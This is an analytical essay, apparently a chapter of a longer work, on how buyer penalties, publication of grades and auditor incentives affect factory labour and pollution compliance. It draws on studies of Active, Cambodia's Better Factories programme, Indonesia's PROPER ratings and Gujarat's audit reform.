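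In October 2014 auditors found 12 new violations at Factory 2, including illegal fines on workers and falsified records of working hours. Quality inspection records showed people working on Sundays when the timesheets recorded no work. The compliance staff escalated the matter immediately. Over the next three months, Active placed $2.3 million of orders there, about as much as in the previous autumn. The factory then fixed nearly all of its violations, and Active dropped it soon afterwards because of poor quality and late deliveries. The factory that took over its products had seven open violations.

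Active did eventually punish another supplier, Factory 101. Its violations rose from 17 to 21 between late 2012 and late 2013, while its orders rose from $468,000 to $616,000 a season. Its manager told Active he would not keep records of how he disciplined workers. In May 2014 Active's staff told the factory they were ending the relationship over working conditions. They moved many of its products to a factory in Latin America with fewer violations, even though Factory 101 had been cutting its prices and the new supplier did not cut its own.

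Across all the factories, Amengual and colleagues estimated the link between violations and orders with this model:

$$\text{Orders}_{it} = \alpha\,\text{Violations}_{i,t-1} + \beta X_{it} + \gamma_i + \eta_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The term $\gamma_i$ gives each factory its own baseline, so the model compares a maker of expensive winter coats with itself rather than with a maker of T-shirts. Similarly, $\eta_t$ gives each season its own baseline, and $X_{it}$ includes other factors that might affect orders, such as prices. The model uses violations from the previous season because Active chooses its factories six to nine months before it issues the orders. If Active had rewarded improvement, $\alpha$ would be negative.

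When a factory moved from the better half of the sample to the worse half, its orders in the next season were $243,000 higher (95% confidence interval $21,000 to $465,000). Controlling for prices and late deliveries barely changed this estimate. Adding controls for recent audits and for the manager who placed the orders reduced it to $217,000. Some other versions of the model gave no significant effect, but none showed that factories gained orders by improving.

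Probably no one at Active meant to reward violations. Growing factories may have both broken more rules and attracted more orders, and separate baselines for each factory would not correct for that. It is safer to conclude that Active's buyers did not consider violations when deciding how much to order.

Terminations followed a different pattern. Active stopped ordering from 13 of 91 factories for at least a year, and 10 of the 13 were in the half with more violations. This is only a correlation, since those factories may also have been worse at delivering on time. Active's records give working conditions as the reason for only one termination in five. If that share applies to these 13, Active dropped two or three factories over working conditions in three and a half years, so a supplier watching closely would not have estimated $t$ to be very high.

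### Why Active left orders alone

The usual explanation, that buyers will not pay the extra cost of better conditions, does not fit Active very well. Factories that lowered their prices did not get more orders either, and if good conditions had made factories uncompetitive, Active should have been dropping the compliant ones.

Active's managers gave more mundane reasons in interviews. Several departments had to agree on each order, usually in a hurry. Active was a small customer, and one manager called meeting the factories' minimum order sizes "the biggest challenge" in negotiations. Active therefore had most styles made in only one factory each. Moving a style to another factory could take months of sampling, so Active often had nowhere else to send a failing factory's orders.

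Purchasing staff also thought of compliance as a yes-or-no question. They considered any factory on the approved list good enough, and some doubted that a factory with serious problems could be on it. Key compliance managers did not attend the meetings that divided orders among factories. This separation made it hard to give an improving factory a little more business, but it did not prevent terminations, because purchasing staff listened when compliance staff said a factory had to be dropped.

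This complicates the common advice that buyers should form long, stable relationships with their suppliers. Stability probably makes factories more willing to listen, and it raises $V$. But Active could not drop its suppliers in the short run, and they may well have realised this. The Fair Labor Association, which sets standards for companies' labour programmes, asks its members to show that their orders correlate with their suppliers' labour evaluations. A company organised like Active would struggle to do that, however sincere it was.

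### Evidence of a small reward

Distelhorst and Locke (2018), in *Does Compliance Pay?*, found that factories gained orders when they met labour and environmental standards. Their data come from a sourcing agent, a company that finds factories for retailers and manages the orders. The agent worked with hundreds of importers, graded each factory from A to D against its own code of conduct, and reported the results to prospective customers. The main analysis follows 2,447 factories in 36 countries from 2009 to 2012 and counts an A or B as compliant.

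In 2012 the average compliant factory received $4.1 million in orders through the agent, and the average noncompliant one $2.5 million. But the compliant factories were larger and had better records on quality and delivery, so a simple comparison exaggerates the reward for compliance. Distelhorst and Locke therefore compared how orders changed at factories whose compliance status changed with how they changed over the same years at factories whose status stayed the same (a difference-in-differences design). Becoming compliant was associated with about $111,000 more in annual orders, which they report as a 4% increase (interval 1% to 7%).

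The 4% figure may understate the reward for a typical factory. The regression behind it uses the logarithm of orders, and its coefficient of 0.143 would normally mean about 15% more orders for a given factory. The 4% appears to come from dividing the dollar gain of a typical, fairly small factory by the average order value, which a minority of very large factories raise. Neither percentage is very precise, because the agent supplied order values only in 13 broad bands.

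The design also cannot rule out another change at the same time, such as a new manager who improved both the factory's conditions and its sales. The estimate barely changed when the researchers added quality and delivery records. When they allowed each factory its own trend, the estimate was similar in size, but the interval included zero.

The evidence that suppliers were rewarded for becoming compliant was somewhat clearer than the evidence that they were penalized for falling out of compliance. The effect was distinguishable from zero only for clothing, which Distelhorst and Locke suggest is because activists had campaigned against sweatshops in that industry for decades. That is plausible, but the estimates for toys, furniture and cookware are imprecise enough that the effect there could be nearly as large.

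The reward for complying may be too small to pay for improvements. At a 2% profit margin, the figure Distelhorst and Locke use for illustration, an extra $111,000 of orders a year yields about $2,200 in profit. If the whole 4% increase came from higher prices instead, the margin would rise to about 6%, which could pay for substantial improvements. The data do not separate price from quantity. The reward was apparently not enough for most factories, since 79% were still noncompliant in 2012.

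The agent's records also leave out each factory's other customers. A factory that improved might have gained orders from retailers that cared about conditions and lost orders from others that did not, so its total business might not have grown.

### How both results can be true

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Active's data show one company's decisions about how much to order from factories it already uses, while the sourcing agent's figures combine the decisions of hundreds of companies. If each of those companies treats compliance as pass or fail, as Active's staff did, a factory that rises from a C to a B becomes acceptable to more customers. Its total orders then grow, even if no customer gives it a larger order for improving. This would explain both results, but neither study tests it.

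The agent may also have been better able to move orders. Its business was matching importers with factories, and it had thousands to choose from, while Active usually had one factory per style. Factories in the agent's system also had a clear grade to aim for. At Active, a factory that corrected three violations out of ten did not cross any threshold that the purchasing staff would have noticed.

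Chance could also explain some of the difference. Active's orders averaged about $400,000 per factory each season, and 4% of that is $16,000. The interval around the Active estimate is more than $400,000 wide, so the study could not realistically have measured a reward that small, though it provides much better evidence against a large one.

Other research is also mixed. Amengual and colleagues cite a survey by Malesky and Mosley (2018) in which Vietnamese exporters were more willing to invest in labour standards for buyers that paid higher mark-ups. They also cite Bartley and Egels-Zandén (2015), who describe Indonesian factories that allowed unions to form, then lost their foreign customers and closed. A manager who knew of those closures might reasonably conclude that compliance is unprofitable, whatever the average across 36 countries.

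### Buyers that make compliance harder

Buyers can also undermine their own standards by how they purchase, as Nike did with its overtime limits. In the condition above, late changes to an order raise $c$, because the factory can then obey the overtime limit only by missing a delivery date or hiring more people at short notice. Low prices and unpaid bills reduce $V$, because they make the buyer's business worth less to the factory. Cancellations unrelated to audits reduce the benefit of passing one.

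In the first invented case, the expected loss was $200,000 and the repairs cost $100,000. If poor purchasing practices halve the value of the buyer's business and double the cost of complying, the expected loss falls to $100,000 and the repairs cost $200,000. The factory then no longer makes the repairs, even though the buyer is just as willing to drop it.

These practices are common even in rich countries. FashionUnited's *New report uncovers unfair practices in UK brand-supplier relationships* gives the results of a survey of 48 British clothing manufacturers between March and October 2025, by the Universities of Nottingham and Leicester and the campaign group Transform Trade:

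| What manufacturers reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Brands did not pay the costs of last-minute changes | 78% |
| Prices did not rise to reflect higher minimum wages | 75% |
| Brands ordered less than the quantity quoted for, at the same unit price | 67% |
| Brands regularly asked for more time to pay | 44% |
| Brands cancelled orders | 31% |
| Sudden changes to orders led to more overtime | 73% |

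Some suppliers said that brands had fined them for late deliveries caused by the brands' own revisions. The sample is small, and manufacturers with grievances may have been more likely to respond. The survey also didn't check suppliers' answers about their customers against order books. Still, the overtime figure suggests that a violation an auditor finds at a factory could have started with a decision at the buyer's head office.

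A larger survey, the Better Buying index, gives a less dramatic picture. Suppliers anonymously rate their customers on matters such as forecasting, price negotiations and payment terms. Cascale, the industry alliance that publishes the index, collected 1,598 ratings of 35 buyers from 1,360 suppliers, and the overall score fell by one point to 66 (Cascale, 2025). The ratings cover the 12 months to April 2025. Cascale's *Better Buying's Latest Report* (2025) notes that the end of that period coincided with new American tariffs and that suppliers in North America were struggling to get paid.

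A one-point fall is small, and the press coverage in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global survey finds fashion brands underperforming on purchasing practices amid global volatility* (2025) describes less of the mass cancellation and non-payment that suppliers faced early in the pandemic. But 23 of the 35 buyers subscribe to Better Buying, which suggests that they care more about purchasing practices than most buyers do, so practices elsewhere in the industry could easily be worse.

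### What threats cost in trust and jobs

Many people who work on labour standards dislike threats, which can make managers less open about problems. When a buyer leaves, it loses any influence over the factory, and the workers are left with fewer orders or lose their jobs.

The concern about trust is reasonable, but factories may still lie when a buyer's official policy doesn't threaten to drop them. Factories 2 and 101 both falsified their working hours while Active was patiently advising them and placing large orders. Perhaps they would have lied more under a stronger threat. Gap's long relationships with factories, without a threat, brought no visible response to a failing grade, so there was little cooperation of that kind for a threat to damage. Neither study measures trust directly.

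The harm to workers is a harder objection to answer. In the British survey, 58% of manufacturers had cut working hours after cancellations and 29% had made workers redundant. A factory that sells most of its output to one buyer has the most to lose if that buyer leaves, and so do its workers, so the threat is strongest where carrying it out would do the most damage. Active's departure from Factory 101 may have been fair to the manager who refused to keep records, but losing the buyer could also hurt his employees, who had been working the forced overtime.

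The invented factory shows when a threat can work without being carried out. Suppose 100 such factories have each failed once. If $t$ is 0.4, they all make the repairs and, provided the repairs work, the buyer drops none of them. If $t$ is 0.15, the expected loss is only $75,000, so none of them makes the repairs, about 50 fail again, and the buyer drops seven or eight. A threat that is slightly too weak can therefore lead to more job losses than a stronger one, without improving any factory. Real factories differ in what they would lose and what repairs would cost, so some will always risk skipping the repairs, as the terminations at Gap show.

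Smaller penalties would do less harm when a buyer has to use them. Amengual and colleagues point out that after the audit that found false records at Factory 2, Active could have held back its orders until the factory had made progress, since 88% of the goods were not due until after July 2015. Workers might lose some hours during such a delay, but they would probably keep their jobs, and the buyer would still be a customer at the next audit. Amengual and colleagues are unsure, however, whether such penalties would achieve enough to make up for the damage to trust.

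## Can publishing the grades do the work of a commercial penalty?

Publishing grades can lead firms to improve even when a bad grade carries no formal penalty. After Indonesia began publishing ratings of factories' water pollution, the plants with poor records cut the concentration of pollution in their wastewater by about a third, compared with plants outside the scheme. The evidence from Cambodian garment factories is more mixed, and the worst factories there did not catch up at all. Customers can also read a published grade and take their orders elsewhere, so part of the improvement may be a response to the loss of business.

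### Cambodia stops naming factories

Cambodia published its factories' results, stopped, and then started again. The International Labour Organization set up the inspection programme, Better Factories Cambodia, in 2001. It later grew into Better Work, whose inspectors did the independent audits in the Gap study. Every garment factory that exports must take part. On each unannounced visit, inspectors check several hundred points of national law and international standards.

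Until November 2006, the programme published a factory's name and its progress on violations after the inspectors' second visit. It then stopped naming factories. The visits continued about every eight months, and buyers signed up to the programme could still see the reports, so the main change was that the public could no longer follow a named factory's progress.

Ang, Brown and colleagues, in *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance* (2012), studied 1,154 factory inspections between 2001 and 2008, each covering about 405 items. They counted a factory's main buyer as having a reputation to protect if it published reports or a website on social responsibility. Among factories with such a buyer, compliance kept rising after November 2006, but more slowly. Among the others it fell, though not to where it had started.

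The slowdown alone is weak evidence. Factories probably make the easiest repairs first, so progress would have slowed anyway. The programme also ended public naming for all factories at the same time, so there was no group of still-named factories for comparison.

The fall among factories without a reputation-conscious buyer is more interesting, because these factories had the least to fear from their main customer. Ang and colleagues think they had been free-riding on the Cambodian garment industry's good name for labour conditions. A factory could break the rules and still benefit from that name as long as nobody could tell which factories were doing so, and publication made free-riding harder.

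One reason these factories did not return completely to their old ways is that some repairs, such as a new fire exit, are permanent. Ang and colleagues also suggest that managers who were forced to treat workers better found that doing so raised productivity or quality. That is plausible, but their paper reports no productivity figures to support it.

### Why compliance looks worse under publication

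In the raw data, publication seems to have lowered compliance. Factories met 83.4% of requirements while the programme was naming them and 89.2% after it stopped. When Ang and colleagues controlled for the type of requirement, the buyer and the factory's unions, publication was associated with compliance about 5 percentage points lower (coefficient −0.051).

The order of events explains most of this. Suppose a factory fits guards to its machines in 2006 because it is worried about being named. The guards are still there in 2007 and 2008, after publication has ended, so the factory passes that item at every later inspection. The inspection that found no guards took place while grades were still being published. Average compliance is therefore higher in the years without publication, even though publication led the factory to fit the guards.

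Ang and colleagues therefore looked at when a factory first met each requirement. The coefficient on publication then became positive, at 0.248, meaning that with publication a factory was about 25 percentage points more likely to newly meet a given requirement.

That figure is hard to interpret because the regression also counts an item as newly met if the factory already complied at its first inspection. First inspections made up about two-thirds of the records from the publication years but only 7% of the later ones, which pushes the coefficient up. The breakdown by visit is more useful. At second visits, the chance of newly meeting a requirement was about 37 percentage points higher under publication, or 20 points counting only inspections between June 2006 and May 2007. By the third visit, the advantage had disappeared.

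If managers feared publication, we would expect a jump at the second visit, because the programme named factories only after that visit. But factories that joined later also met more requirements at the first visit, 88% instead of 83%, and so had fewer easy repairs left to make. The Cambodian data cannot fully separate the two explanations.

### Cambodia names factories again

The programme resumed publication in October 2013, and the first results went online in March 2014. The website shows how each factory does on 21 critical issues, including child labour, freedom to join a union, unlocked emergency exits and the minimum wage. It also lists the factories with the worst overall records, those more than two standard deviations below the average across 52 issues.

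In *Lights On*, Robertson (2019) compared the change in compliance on the 21 critical issues with the change on all other issues. This is better than a simple before-and-after comparison because a drop in foreign orders or a change of manager should affect both kinds of issue at the same factory. Compliance on the critical issues rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to all other issues, and by 4.5 points relative to the low-priority issues outside the list of 52. Robertson also reports the programme's own count, in which the share of factories complying with the critical issues rose from 30% to 46%.

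These gains are relative to those on unpublished issues, and average compliance across all issues fell from 92.0% in 2014 to 88.6% in 2017. If managers moved time and money from unpublished problems to published ones, the comparison counts the shift twice, as a gain on the critical issues and a loss on the others. A factory that unlocks its exits but stops giving proper sick pay improves its public record without necessarily making its workers better off.

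The timing doesn't match closely either. Robertson estimated when the trend in each of eight groups of issues changed direction, and none did so in the first quarter of 2014, when publication officially began. Only two groups went from getting worse to getting better. Emergency preparedness did so in the third quarter of 2013, and the correct payment of bonuses did so at the end of 2014. Factories already knew in 2013 that publication was coming, because the programme had spent months discussing it with them. But Rana Plaza also collapsed that year, which would have drawn attention to emergency exits anyway. Compliance on drinking water and machine guards kept declining through the launch.

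The factories with the worst records showed no benefit from publication. After it resumed, their compliance fell by 3.6 points relative to all other factories and by 5.7 points relative to other factories with below-average records. The journal version, Robertson's *Lights On* (2020), more cautiously reports only that they did not improve relative to the rest.

Robertson attributes this to the factories struggling with everything. Many have around 400 workers, about the same as the poor performers that went out of business, and Cambodian-owned factories are prominent among those that closed. Within the worst group, factories with a reputation-conscious buyer complied much better than those without one. A manager who cannot afford repairs is unable to respond to the website, and has little reason to try if customers never look at it.

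### Indonesia's colour ratings

Indonesian factories were often already breaking the law when the government began grading them. The country's environmental agency had limits on water pollution but too few staff to enforce them, so in June 1995 it started a rating scheme called PROPER. A plant was rated black if it made almost no effort to control its pollution, red if it made some effort but missed the legal standard, blue if it met the standard, and green if it did much better. Gold was for plants that met international standards of excellence, and none received it in the first three years. A bad rating brought no fine. The scheme cost about $350 per firm per year.

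Of the 168 plants that the agency rated in every round, 65% were black or red at the start and 48% were by July 1997. This drop would be unconvincing evidence by itself, partly because of regression to the mean. Some good plants did slip, and nearly a third of the blue ones had a worse colour after six months.

García López, Sterner and Afsah (2004), in *Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution*, therefore used a control group. They took monthly readings between June 1993 and June 1997 from about 80 plants in PROPER and about 56 that were only in an earlier clean-up programme. The readings measure how much oxygen it would take to break down the waste in the water, in two standard versions known as BOD and COD. Leaving out a few details, the model is

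$$\ln E_{it} = \alpha_i + g_s t + \beta_1 P^{(1)}_{it} + \beta_2 P^{(6)}_{it} + \gamma R_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $E_{it}$ is the concentration of pollution at plant $i$ in month $t$. Each plant has its own baseline, $\alpha_i$, and each industry its own trend, $g_s$. $P^{(1)}$ switches on one month after a plant joins PROPER and $P^{(6)}$ six months after, so $\beta_1$ is the immediate effect and $\beta_2$ is any further change. $R$ marks readings that the plant reported itself.

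For plants with poor records before 1995, the BOD estimates were $\beta_1 = -0.178$ and $\beta_2 = -0.212$. Together they give a reduction of

$$1 - e^{-(0.178 + 0.212)} \approx 32\%$$

and the COD figure is 33%. Each step is only a little more than twice its standard error, so the total could easily be a good deal smaller or larger. Among plants with good records there was no immediate change. They had lower readings after six months, but this result disappeared in some versions of the analysis that used a shorter period.

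Plants could have cheated in two obvious ways. They could have added water to lower the concentration of pollution, but García López and colleagues found that water flows had risen by only about 10% at the plants for which they had data, and they estimate that the total amount of pollution fell too. Plants could also have under-reported their pollution. Self-reported BOD readings were lower than the agency's, by about 13% among the poor performers. But most of the readings from those plants came from the agency, and García López and colleagues say that adjusting for the difference did not change the main estimates much.

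A greater worry is that the agency chose which plants to rate, and it chose major polluters. García López and colleagues found no systematic differences between these plants and the control group, but the government may also have been watching the rated plants more closely in other ways.

### Do managers need an audience?

Some of the improvement in Indonesia came before the public had seen the ratings. In June 1995 the agency privately told the first 187 plants their colours and warned them that it would publish the ratings in December. By December, five of the six black plants and 27 of the 103 red ones had a better colour. In the statistical estimates, too, about half of the total reduction came in the first six months.

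At Gap, privately telling suppliers that they had failed, and giving them extra help, produced no detectable improvement. But the Indonesian managers knew when their grades would be made public, while Gap's suppliers before 2016 faced no such date. The Indonesian managers might therefore have responded early because they expected publicity.

The plants may also have been responding to the information itself. Afsah, Blackman and Ratunanda (2004), in *How Do Public Disclosure Pollution Control Programs Work?*, surveyed plants in PROPER and concluded that the ratings worked largely by giving managers information about their own emissions and how to reduce them. Each plant received a one-page checklist of its environmental performance along with its colour rating, and managers said the checklist had made them aware of shortcomings. If this is right, a good part of PROPER's effect came from practical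 help that could have worked without publishing the grades.

The survey does not fully support that conclusion. Afsah and colleagues also found that outside pressure played a part, and they warn that giving managers the same information without publishing it may not be enough. Managers are also more comfortable saying they cleaned up because they learned something useful than because they were embarrassed, so a survey may overstate how much they learned.

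### The trial that could have settled it

In 2017 the Indian state of Maharashtra began a scheme that could have properly separated the two explanations. It rated large plants from one to five stars based on the fine particulate pollution from their smokestacks. According to EPIC-India, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute in India, just under 1,000 plants were eligible, and a randomly selected group entered the scheme first.

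According to the International Growth Centre's project description, *Clearing the air*, some plants would have their stars published and others would get the same information privately. The plan in *Clearing the Air* on the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, was for 79 plants to have public ratings, 40 to have private ratings and 79 to have none. If the private group did better than the plants without ratings, managers must have been acting on what they had learned about their own plants. Any further improvement in the public group would have come from other people seeing the ratings.

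No results on pollution appear to have been published. The trial ran from 2017 to 2019, according to *Increasing the Transparency of Environmental Regulation in India*, a web page by the research network J-PAL, but the page still lists the results as forthcoming. *Strengthening Environmental Regulations Through Transparency* (Sudarshan, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) reports that Maharashtra has rated more than 400 plants and that Odisha and Jharkhand have started their own schemes, but it gives no estimate of the effect on emissions. So three states have adopted star ratings without published evidence from the trial that they reduce pollution.

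Even if results appear, they may not answer the question about audiences. J-PAL describes a larger trial of 700 plants, about half with public ratings and the rest as a comparison group. It does not mention a private group. The original plan was also small for this purpose, with 79 plants in one group and 40 in the other. A simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, though repeated readings from each plant would help.

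### Buyers and investors

Several groups can act on a published grade, and they have different ways of making a bad one costly:

| Who reacts | What they can do | Is it a market consequence? |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers and consumers | Order less, leave, or never start buying | Yes |
| Investors and banks | Sell shares or charge more for loans | Not directly, but it costs the firm money |
| Regulators | Inspect more often, fine the firm or close the site | No, it is a legal penalty |
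| Neighbours and workers | Complain, protest, or demand better conditions | No |
| Managers themselves | Learn about a problem, or feel ashamed of it | No |

The buyers' route is still a market consequence, because the factory can lose orders even if nobody threatens it and the body that publishes the grade has no commercial power. Publication could also make up for the weakness of small buyers. In the invented example from the last section, a small buyer that often dropped failing factories gave a factory an expected loss of only $20,000, while repairs cost $100,000. If six such buyers could all read the grade and each reacted in the same way, without needing to talk to each other, the expected loss would be $120,000, which is more than the repairs would cost.

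Publishing the grades can substitute for a commercial penalty only if buyers read the grades and care about them. Ang and colleagues found that Cambodian factories with a reputation-conscious buyer complied with about 4 percentage points more of the requirements than factories without one, although good factories may attract such buyers. Compliance among the other factories fell after 2006, which suggests that publicity had influenced them in some other way. Or they may have hoped to win better customers and seen less reason to keep a clean record once it was private.

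A falling share price is a borderline case of a commercial penalty. Investors do not place orders, so the fall is not a loss of business, but it can reflect a fear that customers or regulators will react. García López and colleagues cite a study of 130 American firms by Konar and Cohen (1997), in which bad publicity about toxic emissions went together with falling share prices. The firms whose shares fell most later cut their emissions most. Few garment factories in Cambodia would have publicly traded shares, so this pressure would rarely apply to them.

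Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, studied ratings meant for investors. KLD, an agency that graded companies for socially responsible funds, began covering many more firms in the early 2000s. Among the several hundred American companies Chatterji and Toffel followed, those that got a poor first rating improved more on toxic emissions than the others did. Most of the difference came from firms in heavily regulated industries and firms that could improve cheaply, so those managers may not have been responding only to investors.

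### Regulators, neighbours and workers

When the agency that publishes a rating can also impose fines, it is hard to tell whether a firm fears the publicity or the fines. PROPER had no penalties of its own, but when the agency published a red or black rating, it announced to the whole country that the plant was breaking the law. García López and colleagues point out that collecting the data may itself have signaled that the authorities were becoming more serious. A manager could reasonably have expected enforcement to follow. The Maharashtra researchers also planned to check whether publication made the regulator more or less likely to act against a plant.

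Pressure from neighbours also has some effect, at least where they have influence. India's Green Rating Project graded the country's largest pulp and paper plants, and *Does Disclosure Reduce Pollution?* reports that only the dirty plants cut their pollution significantly, and that the response was stronger in wealthier communities. People in wealthier places may be better at complaining, or officials may listen to them more. Neighbours have less reason to complain about a garment factory's overtime records than about its smoke.

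The best evidence that publicity has an effect beyond that of a fine comes from the United States. In 2009 the federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, began to issue press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compares employers just above the cutoff with those just below it, much as Amengual and Distelhorst did with Gap's pass mark. The two groups paid almost the same amount, but those above the cutoff also got a press release, and so more publicity.

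Johnson mainly studied other workplaces nearby. Later inspections of workplaces in the same industry and within five kilometres found 73% fewer violations if the original employer had been the subject of a press release. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Publishing a bad result may therefore mainly affect firms that have not yet had one, and studies of the graded firms alone would miss that effect.

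Part of this could be fear of the regulator, since a manager who reads about a neighbour's $40,000 fine learns both that OSHA issues press releases and that it is active in the area. Johnson thinks employers worried mainly about how their own workers would react. Workers can use a published violation to demand changes, and they know better than any customer whether the employer has made them. The same press release would probably give workers much less bargaining power in a Cambodian factory where managers control the union, or in a town with no other jobs.

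## Can a grade be trusted when the audited firm has a stake in it?

A grade is hard to trust when the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors working on those terms falsely reported 29% of pollution readings as within the legal limit. After researchers changed how auditors were chosen and paid, most of the false reports disappeared and the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. Labour audits can have the same conflict of interest, and factories can also deceive honest auditors.

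### What a false pass is worth

The stronger the threat behind a grade, the more a factory gains from a pass it does not deserve. Take the invented factory from earlier, which has failed once, would have to spend $100,000 on repairs, and has a 50% chance of failing again without them. A guaranteed pass saves it the cost of the repairs or the expected loss from doing nothing, whichever is smaller:

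$$\text{value of a false pass} = \min(c,\; f \times t \times V)$$

If the large buyer rarely drops anyone, the expected loss is $25,000, and a false pass is worth no more than that. If the buyer often drops factories that fail twice, the expected loss is $200,000. Without a false pass, the factory would then make the repairs, so a false pass saves it the $100,000 they cost. Human Rights Watch reported audit fees of at most a few thousand dollars, far less than a false pass is worth in either case.

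Audits can go wrong without bribery. If factories pick their own auditors, an auditor who reports everything will lose customers to one who reports less. This leniency undoes the buyer's threat, even if the buyer is as strict as ever. Suppose a lenient auditor cuts the factory's chance of failing again from 50% to 5%. The factory's expected loss falls from $200,000 to $20,000, so it no longer makes the repairs.

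### How plants in Gujarat bought their audits

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator.

The court had anticipated the conflict of interest. Auditors need technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no auditing firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator can disqualify an auditor who files false reports. But in interviews for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. The regulator barely looked at them,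 and industry went to court to have the audits abolished on the grounds that the regulator never followed them up.

Many auditors were also paid too little to have taken all the measurements they reported. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Some reports sold for as little as 10,000.

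### Four changes at once

The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with all 473 plants that had to submit these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half carried on as before. For the other half, chosen at random, they made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
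3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there did not know this might happen, and the results never went to the regulator. Comparing these measurements with the auditors' reports shows how inaccurate ordinary audits were.

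Fine dust from boiler chimneys is the clearest case. The legal limit is 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported 93% of plants as within the limit and put 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% over the limit. If plants had been aiming for the limit, the colleges' readings would have bunched there too. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, presumably because it was cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure a low one. So the audits didn't help a regulator identify the clean plants either.

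Across all the pollutants, 56% of the colleges' readings were within the limit, compared with about 85% of the auditors'. The 29-point gap is the share of readings that were false passes. The researchers favoured plants whose auditors also worked under the new system, so the statewide figure could be somewhat different. The reform cut false passes by about 80%, but auditors at the reformed plants still put 39% of dust readings in the band just below the limit, where the colleges found 14%.

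In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditing firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system, so better auditors don't explain the difference. This is encouraging for anyone designing an audit, including an audit of an AI developer, because it suggests that auditors' terms of work matter more than finding unusually honest people.

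### Which of the four changes mattered?

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts would work badly alone. Auditors who got higher pay but no re-checks could take the extra money without doing better audits. Re-checks without random assignment would leave auditors competing for customers who want leniency, and random assignment at the old prices would leave them unable to afford the measurements.

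Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell gradually during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second, when auditors began to receive a bonus for accuracy. The fall might mean that plants were getting cleaner, but the jump suggests that auditors had also been under-reporting pollution and that the bonus made them more careful. Auditors under the old system also reported more accurately after a college had recently re-checked one of their plants. Neither comparison was randomised, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

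Reputation might keep auditors accurate instead, since an auditor known for accuracy could charge more. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence of this even in Gujarat, but it was evidently not enough to keep audits there accurate. They also write that in every market they know of, the audited party hires the auditor. That seems too strong for clothing, where the buyer often picks and pays the auditing firm. A buyer has more reason than a factory to want the truth, although perhaps not when the buyer urgently needs the goods.

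### Accurate reports worked because penalties already existed

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves. Average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution, and the estimate for air pollution was close to zero.

The average depends heavily on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 0.5% of readings shrinks the effect to 0.14 standard deviations, and capping the top 1% shrinks it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, because the plants had bad records and their other samples were also far above average. That is reasonable, but the size of the effect is much less certain than the improvement in the auditors' honesty.

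The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only an estimated 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The plants that cleaned up started so far above the limit that they could make large cuts and still be breaking the law. At plants that discharged their wastewater without further treatment, one standard measure of water pollution averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30.

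The regulator's penalties probably explain which plants responded. It threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10% of the time when its own inspectors found a plant less than 1.5 times over the limit, and more than 70% of the time when they found one more than ten times over. The regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants at least once in the year before the experiment. An honest report therefore carried little risk for a plant slightly over the limit but a serious risk for an extreme polluter.

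In the terms used for factories, the reform raised $f$, the chance of getting caught, in a setting where $t$ and $V$ were already high. If the regulator had never closed any plants, better audits might have measured pollution accurately without reducing it. Gap's experience before 2016 looks somewhat similar. Its audits were good enough to find many violations, but a failing grade made no visible difference.

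Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### Twice as many inspections, little change

Doubling the rate of government inspections, an obvious alternative to reforming audits, raised compliance only slightly. The same researchers tested this in Gujarat at about the same time and reported the result in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018).

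J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes the design of the experiment, which covered 960 plants, including the 473 in the audit study. Each of the 481 treatment plants was guaranteed an inspection at the start of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each of the next three quarters. The extra visits went to randomly chosen plants, so the regulator could not direct them to plants where it expected problems.

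*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a 2014 working paper by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports that the scheme more than doubled both inspectors' visits and the number of plants cited for violations, the usual measures of an inspection programme. But compliance rose by only 4 percentage points, a result on the edge of statistical significance, and average pollution did not fall significantly. Most of the improvement came from plants close to the limit, whereas the audit reform had led the dirtiest plants to improve.

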